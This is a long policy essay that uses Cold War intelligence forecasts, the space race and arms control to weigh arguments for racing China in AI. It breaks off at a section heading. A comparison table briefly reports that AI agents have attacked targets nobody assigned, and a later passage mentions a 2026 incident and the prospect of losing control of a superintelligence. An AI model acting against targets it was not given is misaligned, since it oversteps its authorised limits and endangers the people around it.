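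Compton had seen no intelligence on the German program. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on the blog Restricted Data that Compton assumed the Germans were as clever and as well informed as the Americans. That was a sensible precaution, because the two programs were at a similar stage and the Germans did understand the possibilities. It also helped Compton, who wanted the American project to move faster. But at about the time the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond their means, and that nobody else was likely to succeed.

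By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite doubts remained. The Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers, followed Allied troops into Europe to seize documents, materials and German physicists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently wasn't fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

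The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a small chance of one could justify almost anything. The project's purpose had also changed, from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear there was no race with the Nazis.

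In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The original Manhattan Project gives this proposal some support, since the Americans of 1942 had good reason to start work before they knew what Germany was doing. But it is also a warning, because Germany dropped out of the race almost as soon as the American effort began in earnest, and the Americans didn't stop when they found out. A government that started a crash program for AGI out of fear of China would need to decide beforehand what evidence would persuade it to slow down.

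### The bomber gap

In March 1956, American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison jet bombers and 35 Bear turboprop bombers. They expected it to have some 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, according to the CIA's declassified estimate, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). The analysts admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they had partly relied on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

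In July 1955, American attachés at an air show in Moscow watched Soviet Bison bombers fly past in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as the 28 they had shown. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the same ten planes, perhaps every Bison then in existence, had apparently flown past more than once. Nobody has confirmed this, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on the missile gap. The push to build more American bombers intensified after the show, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

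The analysts also estimated how many bombers the Soviets could make. They worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime aerial photographs, and assumed that two shifts of workers would become more efficient with practice and that a second factory would open later. They arrived at an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American studies of possible targets suggested that an attack on the United States would also take about 500, and the match made the estimate more convincing than it should have been.

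A group of CIA economists found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the planes' tails. The Air Force assumed that the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. But the numbers in the attachés' photographs ended only in 0 to 4, which suggested batches of five. In batches of ten, about half the planes would have had numbers ending in 5 to 9, and the chance of photographing ten planes at random without seeing one of these would have been less than one in a thousand. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also had an interest in a high estimate, because a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the economists.

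U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that their photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers. In 1957 the intelligence agencies still forecast 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, and they cut this to between 100 and 200 only in 1958, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

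### The missile gap

The Soviet Union gave Americans a new fear when it tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Intelligence officials could now explain the missing bombers by saying Moscow had chosen to build missiles instead. In November they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts had essentially crossed out "bombers," written in "ICBMs" and kept the number. The United States planned to have 65 of its own Atlas missiles by 1961.

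Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

The agencies issued their most important forecast in February 1960. They based the low end on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The CIA (1960) also considered how many missiles Soviet planners would want, given the American targets they would have to hit. The table compares the forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

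| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the US estimate of Soviet missile launchers for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The State Department's text of the *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that the agencies agreed more than 200 launchers by then was unlikely. Their range allowed for doubt about how many factories were working, but not about whether Moscow wanted many of these missiles. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few. The missile was huge, needed elaborate launch sites and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, so they waited for a smaller one.

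There were signs of this decision. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, knew that his company needed at least 20 tests before a missile was ready. He believed the forecast of 500, so he concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. An official search found none. The next year a panel of outside experts, which had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July, learned in August that there had been only 15. Analysts also listed about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs, but could confirm only the test range.

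Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force answered, correctly, that American spies had not looked everywhere. Some officers in its bomber command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

The agencies' forecasts closely followed their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to the Air Force, expected 200, and the CIA expected 400. But the Soviets had only 91 launchers, so even the Army and Navy's forecast was more than double the actual number. Self-interest explains the agencies' disagreement better than their shared overestimate. The CIA's own review, *History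 of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), attributes the errors mainly to a lack of evidence. It adds that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had to because the threat was so important.

Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to be president, took up Lanphier's claims. He and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Most of these critics had heard only the Air Force's numbers. The CIA's director briefed Kennedy on the competing estimates that July, according to Military Wiki. Kennedy's charge was wrong, but he had not invented it, since on election day the official forecast was still roughly 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Eisenhower doubted the charge because he had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap and had seen secret photographs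 that he could not mention in public.

The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. In August the first successful American spy satellite, part of the CORONA program, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Each new satellite left fewer places where hundreds of missiles could be hidden. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

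That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). By then they had covered more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force dissented and forecast 250. The new evidence did support the earlier estimate that the Soviets had many medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Bird and Bird judge that America was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

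### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Twelve years before that correction, the CIA had made the opposite mistake by underestimating the Soviet atomic bomb program. In October 1946 its analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, and the Soviets tested a bomb five days later. The CIA historian Donald Steury observes that the forecast became more precise but less accurate as the analysts did more work on it (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

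The analysts had based their estimates on the Soviet supply of uranium, which a bomb requires and which they thought they could measure. Prewar surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up supplies abroad and restricted exports of equipment. The CIA concluded that these controls were working and that the Soviet program was short of materials. But the Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals and were learning to process poor ore.

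An agent in East Germany had provided a strong clue. From late 1946 a chemical plant at Bitterfeld was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal, and shipping it to the Soviet Union. It soon sent 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. CIA analysts saw that the shipments implied two large reactors, but they trusted the old surveys over the new evidence and decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run the reactors.

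American analysts also used their own country's project as a timetable for the Soviet one, which ignored the advantages of following a leader, or what AI researchers would now call drafting. The Soviets had spies in the American program, German scientists, and published American research, and they knew that a bomb would work. In August 1953 they surprised the United States again by testing a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

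### Biological weapons after the treaty of 1972

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. A British draft had included inspections, but the Americans and Soviets took them out. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

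The Soviet biological weapons program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them run by Biopreparat, an organization that was civilian in name only. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest program of its kind. The West got a detailed account only when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

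American and British leaders then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. When an official from Biopreparat brought a written denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, but as of 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

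This is the best historical support for the premise that no agreement can be trusted, though the treaty had no inspections and so is weak evidence about treaties that do. American deception may also have made things worse. Until 1971 a double agent was telling the Soviets that the United States still had a secret program. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this did not cause the decision to break the treaty. But his earlier book with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the Soviets made more anthrax because they falsely believed in an American program, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both conclusions can be true, since a government can decide to cheat for other reasons and then cheat more out of fear.

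### What outsiders can count in AI

Analysts of Chinese AI have one major advantage over their Cold War predecessors, because anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models. No American had seen a Soviet ICBM up close when the missile gap began. Current estimates of China's lag are therefore based on how the models perform rather than on China's capacity to build them. British and American testers needed only a week to find that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than the best American models.

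Chips and data centers are also fairly easy to count. Analysts can estimate how many chips China makes and imports, although smuggling and rented computers abroad make the total less certain, and satellites can photograph a large data center. But unlike an ICBM launcher, which had only one use, a data center's chips can either train a frontier model or answer customers' questions, and analysts can't tell which from a photograph.

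Counting chips could lead analysts to repeat either Cold War mistake. They might calculate the largest AI project that China's chips and electricity could support, assume that Beijing wants it, and report the result as a forecast, as the Air Force did when it used floor space to predict 500 bombers. Or they might treat chips as the CIA treated uranium ore, and conclude that China can't catch up because it has too few. Better training methods and distillation can make up for some of the shortage, as poor ore and espionage did for the Soviets. If a Chinese company released a model far better than its known chips should allow, that would be a clue like the calcium from Bitterfeld, and analysts should doubt the chip count.

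Unreleased models, research methods and intentions are much harder to observe. A company can keep its best model to itself for months, and a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and some computer files. In this respect AI resembles the Soviet biological weapons program more than the missile program, because the most important facts may come from a defector or a spy. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to release good models, which Soviet weapons laboratories never had, but a secret government project would not have that reason either.

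The largest error in the missile forecasts came from misjudging Soviet intentions. Soviet factories probably could have built many more ICBMs, but Soviet leaders chose not to. Satellites could not show that decision directly, and analysts inferred it only after failing to find the expected launch sites. The lack of a visible Chinese superintelligence project is similar evidence about China's intentions.

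### The direction of error

American officials exaggerated the German bomb program, the Soviet bomber force and the Soviet ICBM force. But the Soviets built atomic and thermonuclear bombs sooner than American officials expected, and for years those officials did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. The record therefore supports neither the claim that such fears are always exaggerated nor the claim that rivals are always further ahead than they look.

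Three mistakes in each direction also don't mean that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. These cases are famous because the mistakes were large and had serious consequences. The accurate forecast of September 1961 gets much less attention than the bad one it replaced. Suppose that American agencies made 200 important estimates during the Cold War, of which 170 were about right, 20 too high and 10 too low. A historian who picked the three best-known mistakes of each kind would find an even split and no successes.

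Underestimates may also be missing from the list because they are harder to discover. Complete satellite coverage can show that a suspected missile force does not exist, but a secret program may never be found. The biological weapons program might have stayed hidden for much longer without the defector of 1989.

The missile gap estimates took their assumptions, and even their number, from the bomber gap, so it is debatable whether the two count as separate mistakes. The German scare is just as hard to classify, because Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942 but Groves's remaining doubts in early 1945 were much less so.

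The mistakes follow a pattern, although six cases are too few to establish it firmly. The forecasts of bombers and missiles were too high because analysts projected several years ahead from what a rival could build and what they assumed it wanted. The forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb was too late because analysts put too much weight on a single shortage. An analyst of Chinese AI can check for both mistakes, but can't correct them by moving a forecast a few months earlier or later. Officials who had learned from the surprise of 1949 to expect the worst would have been even more inclined to believe in the missile gap.

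## The space race as a model for AI

The race to the Moon suits the race argument better than the missile gap does, because the United States started behind and won. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan opens by saying that America and its allies must win in AI "just like we won the space race," as quoted in The Hill. According to ZNetwork, David Sacks has made the same comparison, but he thinks far more depends on AI because it will decide which countries are this century's superpowers.

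The comparison implies an argument with four steps. A rival's surprise achievement alarms the country, the alarm leads to a national mobilization, the mobilization produces a victory, and the victory brings lasting benefits. The first two steps happened after 1957, but the victory owed much to Soviet mistakes, and most of the lasting benefits did not depend on winning.

### "Sputnik moments" since 2017

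Americans began comparing AI to Sputnik in 2017, the year China published its plan to lead the world in AI. That November Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company, said America needed a national AI strategy. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017) reported that Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, heard him and pictured Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations. The same month, Allen and Husain's *The next space race is artificial intelligence* called AI "the next giant leap for mankind." Allen, a retired general, sat on the board of an AI company, and Husain ran one. A sponsored article by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which Transformer cites, called the technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Gregory Allen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted "a surge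 of focus and funding" like the one that followed Sputnik.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" came back in January 2025, when the investor Marc Andreessen applied it to DeepSeek's R1 model. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *من سبوتنيك إلى ديب سيك* takes Andreessen's remark as an admission that America's lead was smaller than Silicon Valley had assumed, rather than a claim that China had gone ahead. In July 2026, Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* applied the phrase to Moonshot's Kimi K3, but argued only that America was falling behind in open models.

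Chinese state media reject the comparison. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) says the comparison reflects a Cold War habit of treating every foreign advance as a threat, and presents DeepSeek's open release as a public good for all humanity. It also objects to American limits on chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible national project in which the US government would centralize frontier AI development or back one company. It names Apollo and the Manhattan Project as the obvious precedents. It warns that such a project could spur China to race or to threaten sabotage, but adds that the government could more easily slow AI development later if it had fewer developers to coordinate.

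American AI is already well funded by the standards of the space race. At its peak in the mid-1960s, NASA received a little over 4 percent of the federal budget, or about 0.75 percent of the economy. The same share of today's economy would be about $230 billion a year, and private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. *Čína v AI dohání Ameriku*, from the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, puts spaceflight at less than 1 percent of the American economy in the Apollo years and the capital that a few large private companies have for AI at more than 2 percent. The case for an Apollo-style AI program therefore has to rest on something other than a shortage of funds, such as government control.

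### Why a small satellite caused a large alarm

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on October 4, 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and carried little more than a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks. Soviet engineers had put aside a more sophisticated design and built this one in a month to beat the Americans.

The United States could have launched a satellite in 1956 with an Army rocket, according to *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart 2022). President Eisenhower preferred a Navy rocket designed for research, partly because he didn't want America to seem to be militarizing space. There is also evidence that he saw an advantage in the Soviets going first. Sputnik passed over other countries without their permission, which helped establish that American spy satellites could do the same.

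Sputnik also gave American officials little new information about Soviet military power, because Moscow had announced a working long-range missile 38 days earlier, but it did change what people around the world believed. Barnhart calls the space race a prestige race, a competition to shape beliefs about which country is superior. Prestige depends on what people think others believe. A country gains it through feats that everyone can see and understand but few other countries can match. By 1960, more than half of the Europeans in an American survey expected Soviet science to overtake America's within ten years.

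Domestic politics made the alarm worse. Eisenhower told officials to play down talk of a race, while Democrats who wanted to be president, notably Lyndon Johnson, held hearings on American weakness. The public was calmer than the politicians, and only half of those polled by Gallup said the launch had surprised them. But Eisenhower gradually gave way and asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defense, admitting that two thirds of it was more to steady public opinion than to meet a real need. The first attempt to launch an American satellite went ahead that December despite scientists' warnings of technical problems, and the rocket exploded two seconds after liftoff.

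DeepSeek's R1 resembled Sputnik in several ways. It reached the top of the app download charts, where people who knew nothing about AI could see it, though it did not put China ahead. Three years earlier, Barnhart had suggested that AI breakthroughs were often too obscure to set off a prestige race, and that this might be why Washington had not yet started one.

The US government responded to R1 differently than it had to Sputnik. After 1957 it paid for schools and research, whereas its 2025 action plan concentrated on export controls, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centers. After Kimi K3, Bessent said sanctions were "on the table." The United States can threaten China's supply of chips, but it had no comparable leverage over the Soviet rocket program.

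### Kennedy's choice of a finish line

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961. Within about a week, an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to find a space program that promised dramatic results and that America could win. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, advised that America had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because the Soviets would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any they had. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade.

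Kennedy cared much more about winning the space race than about the Moon. In 1962 he told the head of NASA that everything the agency did should serve getting there before the Russians. Otherwise, he said, the cost made no sense, because "I am not that interested in space." Barnhart reports that Kennedy had considered other spectacular feats, such as removing salt from seawater, but found none as dramatic. Kennedy said he would have traded space for medical programs or foreign aid if Congress had been willing to pay for them.

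Officials justified the program in much the same way. In *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, the historian John Logsdon quotes a 1963 analysis by the Bureau of the Budget, which was normally cautious about spending. The bureau thought the basic justification for a large space program was that America could not accept the Russians carrying on while it did not. This is a pure race argument because it relies entirely on what the rival is doing, not on what the activity is worth.

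In 1961 the United States was behind in space, so Kennedy chose a goal distant enough to cancel most of the Soviet head start. The country is now ahead in AI, and its leaders need to know how much they can slow down without losing the lead. Later events in the 1960s help answer that question, but Kennedy's decision doesn't.

### The Soviet Moon program

The Soviet Union hesitated before joining the race to the Moon, and its leaders did not approve a crewed landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech (Smithsonian Magazine, 2025). By then the United States had begun a program that at one time employed 400,000 Americans, according to NASA.

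Soviet engineers were also divided. The Diplomat's *The AI Race* describes design bureaus under Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomey that competed for resources and hid their advances from each other. Korolev died in January 1966. His bureau's Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and to save time and money the engineers never test-fired the complete stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The second, on July 3, 1969, ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad, 17 days before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon.

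Because the Soviet N1 Moon rocket never worked, the United States could have landed three years later and still have been first. Nobody in Washington could have known this in advance, and until the late 1980s the Soviet government kept denying that it had tried to land people on the Moon. A slower program would also have been politically risky, since Congress was paying for a race and might have lost interest.

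The Diplomat argues that China has learned from Soviet mistakes and now coordinates its universities, companies and ministries much as NASA did. But coordination may matter less in AI than it did for Apollo. American AI companies lead the world even though they compete for resources and guard their methods from each other, as the Soviet design bureaus did. Rivalry hurt the Soviet bureaus because they shared a budget too small for even one Moon program.

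### What the rivalry paid for

The analogy's best point is that fear of a rival can lead a country to fund things it should have wanted anyway. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put more than $1 billion of federal money into science, mathematics and languages. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later funded the forerunner of the internet and much early AI research. The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* credits the post-Sputnik reforms with new biology textbooks that restored evolution to American classrooms. By 1969 about a tenth of American research spending went through NASA.

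However, the education act, ARPA and NASA all began in 1958, three years before Kennedy chose the Moon and 11 years before anyone landed there. Alarm over Sputnik produced them, and America would have kept them even if a Russian had reached the Moon first.

Winning the space race mainly brought the United States prestige, and the advantage faded. Americans last landed on the Moon in December 1972. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* calls the race inconclusive because the Soviets reached space first, the Americans reached the Moon first, and both then pulled back from further exploration. The landing mattered more than that suggests, since it overshadowed a long series of Soviet firsts, but it didn't settle who would lead in space. In October 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared a "new space race" with China, which plans a crewed Moon landing before 2030 (Newsweek's *NASA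 Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*). NASA hopes to return to the Moon in 2028.

The Soviet Union lost prestige in 1969 but no territory or military strength, and it went on to launch the first space station in 1971. *The myth of the “new space race”*, published in The Space Review in 2019, argued that China's leaders were obsessed with avoiding the Soviet Union's fate and knew how ruinous competing for prestige could be.

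### Offers to go to the Moon together

Kennedy tried several times to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space instead of racing it. In his inaugural address he proposed that the two countries "explore the stars together," and a White House task force spent the following months looking for joint projects. Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* describes the decision to race as a reversal of his preference for cooperation. Nine days after his Moon speech, he still asked Khrushchev in Vienna, "Why don't we do it together?" Khrushchev at first seemed interested, but the next day he reportedly said that disarmament had to come first, according to NASA's *President Kennedy and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev*. In March 1962 Kennedy wrote to him with smaller proposals, such as a shared system of weather satellites and joint mapping of the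 Earth's magnetic field.

The Cuban missile crisis that October brought the two countries close to nuclear war. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* describes it as the catalyst for possible cooperation in space. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Kennedy then made his offer in public on September 20, when he asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" (JFK Library, *Address at 18th U.N. General Assembly, 20 September 1963*, 1963). Smith's *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (1963) reported that the Soviet foreign minister called the speech "very good." Kennedy also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft.

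Khrushchev turned down the joint expedition because he feared it would expose Soviet missile secrets. According to ZNetwork, his son Sergei said in 1997 that Khrushchev had changed his mind by early November 1963, having decided that his country would learn more from American technology than it would give away. Kennedy was assassinated that month. This is one person's recollection more than 30 years later. Congress was also hostile to the idea and barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. A joint landing was probably never likely, but Kennedy, who had said in 1962 that beating the Russians was the only justification for the expense, was willing to give up the race a year later.

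The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules while they were still racing. The Outer Space Treaty, which *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) dates to January 27, 1967, took effect that October. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any country to claim territory on the Moon. Because the rivals had agreed two and a half years before the landing that the winner would not own the Moon, both had less to fear from losing. The treaty had gaps, and the Soviets later deployed missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead through only part of an orbit.

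In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Engineers from the two countries had designed compatible docking equipment and shared technical details of their spacecraft. This was six years after the Moon landing, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is better evidence that rivals can agree during a race.

Writers on AI draw different lessons from this history. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses a book by Harding that uses the space race to argue that democracies can give citizens a say in how AI develops. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott regrets that American officials have retreated from the cooperative spirit of the 1967 treaty.

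### Apollo and AI compared

| | Race to the Moon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land a person and bring them home | No agreed definition of AGI or of winning |
| Developers | Two governments and their contractors or design bureaus | Mostly private companies that compete with each other |
| Who bears the risk of failure | Mainly astronauts and launch crews | Also users, other companies and possibly everyone |
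| Spread and revenue | Few copies and almost no customers | Large sales, and many models that anyone can download |
| Ability to act against its makers | None | Agents have already attacked targets nobody assigned |
| Cost of coming second | Mostly prestige | Sales and influence, and perhaps military power |

The last row supports the race argument. As Sacks says, a country that came second in AI could lose much more than the Soviet Union did in 1969. Critics who reject the comparison because AI affects the whole economy, while spaceflight affected a few industries, are also giving a reason to worry more about losing. But if AI and spaceflight differ this much, Apollo provides no evidence about how large that loss would be. People who think it would be large have to show this another way, for instance by explaining how a lead in AI would become military dominance.

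AI's commercial value also makes the race harder to end. After Apollo 11 landed, the US government could cut NASA's budget, and it canceled the last three planned landings. Scott points out that milestones such as reaching orbit gave the public a sense of closure that AI development lacks. An AI company that puts off safety work until it has won may never feel free to start it, because customers will always want a better model and competitors will always be building one.

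Space and AI are more alike in their military uses. The rockets of the space race came out of programs to deliver nuclear warheads, and The Intercept criticized earlier Sputnik comparisons for leaving this out. Advanced chips also have both civilian and military uses. Even so, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

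Prestige probably matters in both the space race and AI, but AI gives governments more choice about how to seek it. Barnhart suggests that a country could win admiration by using AI to solve a persistent social problem. This would satisfy some of the desire for national greatness without anyone having to build superintelligence first.

### The accidents of 1967 and the cost of stopping

On the day the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire on the launch pad. They were rehearsing the first crewed Apollo flight in a capsule full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and they could not open the hatch in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

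The review board found faults in design, workmanship and quality control. The manufacturer had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made. The board concluded that the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected mundane questions of crew safety. Its main findings concerned equipment and procedures rather than the deadline, but a hurried program would be expected to leave work unfinished. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule.

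Three months later the Soviets launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov aboard. Two uncrewed test flights had gone badly, and a third spacecraft had been lost when its rocket exploded on the pad. Komarov died when his parachute failed to open properly. Soviet investigators traced the failure to the parachute's container, and historians also blame political pressure for another spectacular success. A second Soyuz with the same defect was due to launch the next day with three people aboard. Controllers canceled it only because Soyuz 1 was already having other problems.

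Both countries then stopped launching people, the Americans for more than 20 months and the Soviets for 18. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin air for launch. Meanwhile it kept testing rockets and spacecraft without crews. It still landed people on the Moon before Kennedy's deadline.

The Apollo 1 fire is the most useful part of the space race for the argument about slowing AI. After the fire killed three astronauts, NASA stopped crewed flights for well over a year, fixed what had gone wrong and still reached the Moon first. Most of the program continued, so this was closer to pacing than to a full pause. NASA also had some luck, because the Soviet Union had stopped its crewed flights too. And NASA acted only after the deaths, whereas Amodei wants AI companies to slow down before a catastrophe.

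Supporters of faster AI development can cite Apollo 8. In the summer of 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon. NASA decided to send a crew there in December, on the first crewed flight of its Saturn V rocket. On the rocket's previous flight, two engines had shut down early and violent vibrations had shaken the vehicle. The mission succeeded, but NASA's engineers had traced the faults and tested fixes on the ground beforehand, so the flight is better evidence for taking a calculated risk than for skipping safety work.

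The space race gives some support to the view that a country can make a long halt for safety without losing if its rival is well behind. It also suggests that rivalry can push both sides into unnecessary risks. It gives little support to the claim that the more reckless side wins. Soviet engineers skipped a major ground test of the N1 rocket and lost, though lack of money and Korolev's death also hurt them.

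Learning from accidents may not be safe enough for AI. The disasters of 1967 killed four people, but engineers could examine the wreckage and try again. Developers had a similar chance after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, but they might not get one after losing control of a superintelligence. Stopping was also simpler in 1967, because one agency ran the American crewed Moon program and could ground all its crews. If a single AI company stopped after an accident today, its American competitors could keep going.

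## Agreements and deterrence as alternatives to racing

The race argument assumes that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, that the American lead is short, and that losing it would be terrible. Even if all of this is true, the United States could slow down safely if China slowed at the same time, so the argument must also assume that no agreement can be trusted. But agreements don't depend on trust alone. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet they kept to several arms-control agreements for years because each could see for itself most of what the other was doing.

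### Four ways to slow down

People who argue about slowing AI often run together four policies that ask very different things of China.

| Policy | What it needs from China | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | No promise, but progress slow enough for the American lead to outlast the pause | China overtakes the United States |
| Pause conditional on China's | A decision to stop, and some outward sign of it | China continues in secret, or each country waits for the other to stop first |
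| Verified limits on both countries | A declaration of its chips and consent to inspections | China refuses inspectors or hides chips |
| A lead kept by export controls and spent on safety | No consent, as long as it stays behind | China gets chips or models anyway, or the United States never spends the lead |

The Sanders–Casar bill is close to a unilateral pause. Pause AI and Yudkowsky want limits on both the US and China, while Amodei wants to use a protected lead and seek any limits that can be verified.

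A conditional pause deserves more attention than it gets. Washington could offer to halt training runs above a certain size once China had halted its own, and to restart if China restarted. Making the offer would not reduce the US lead, and if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, both should want the pause. A Chinese refusal would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might just object to being frozen in second place.

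The leader in such a deal can tolerate some cheating if it finds out in time. If both countries stopped and China secretly resumed at its usual speed, China would need about six and a half months to reach the current American level. The United States could notice after three months, restart and still be ahead. But if automated research had doubled China's speed, those three months would use up almost the whole lead. China has no lead to protect it, and any American cheating would widen the existing gap, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to insist on strict checks.

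Export controls make inspections harder to arrange because they push China to smuggle chips and build its own. Inspectors would have more trouble counting those chips than chips from a few foreign factories that keep good records.

### How the Cold War rivals checked each other

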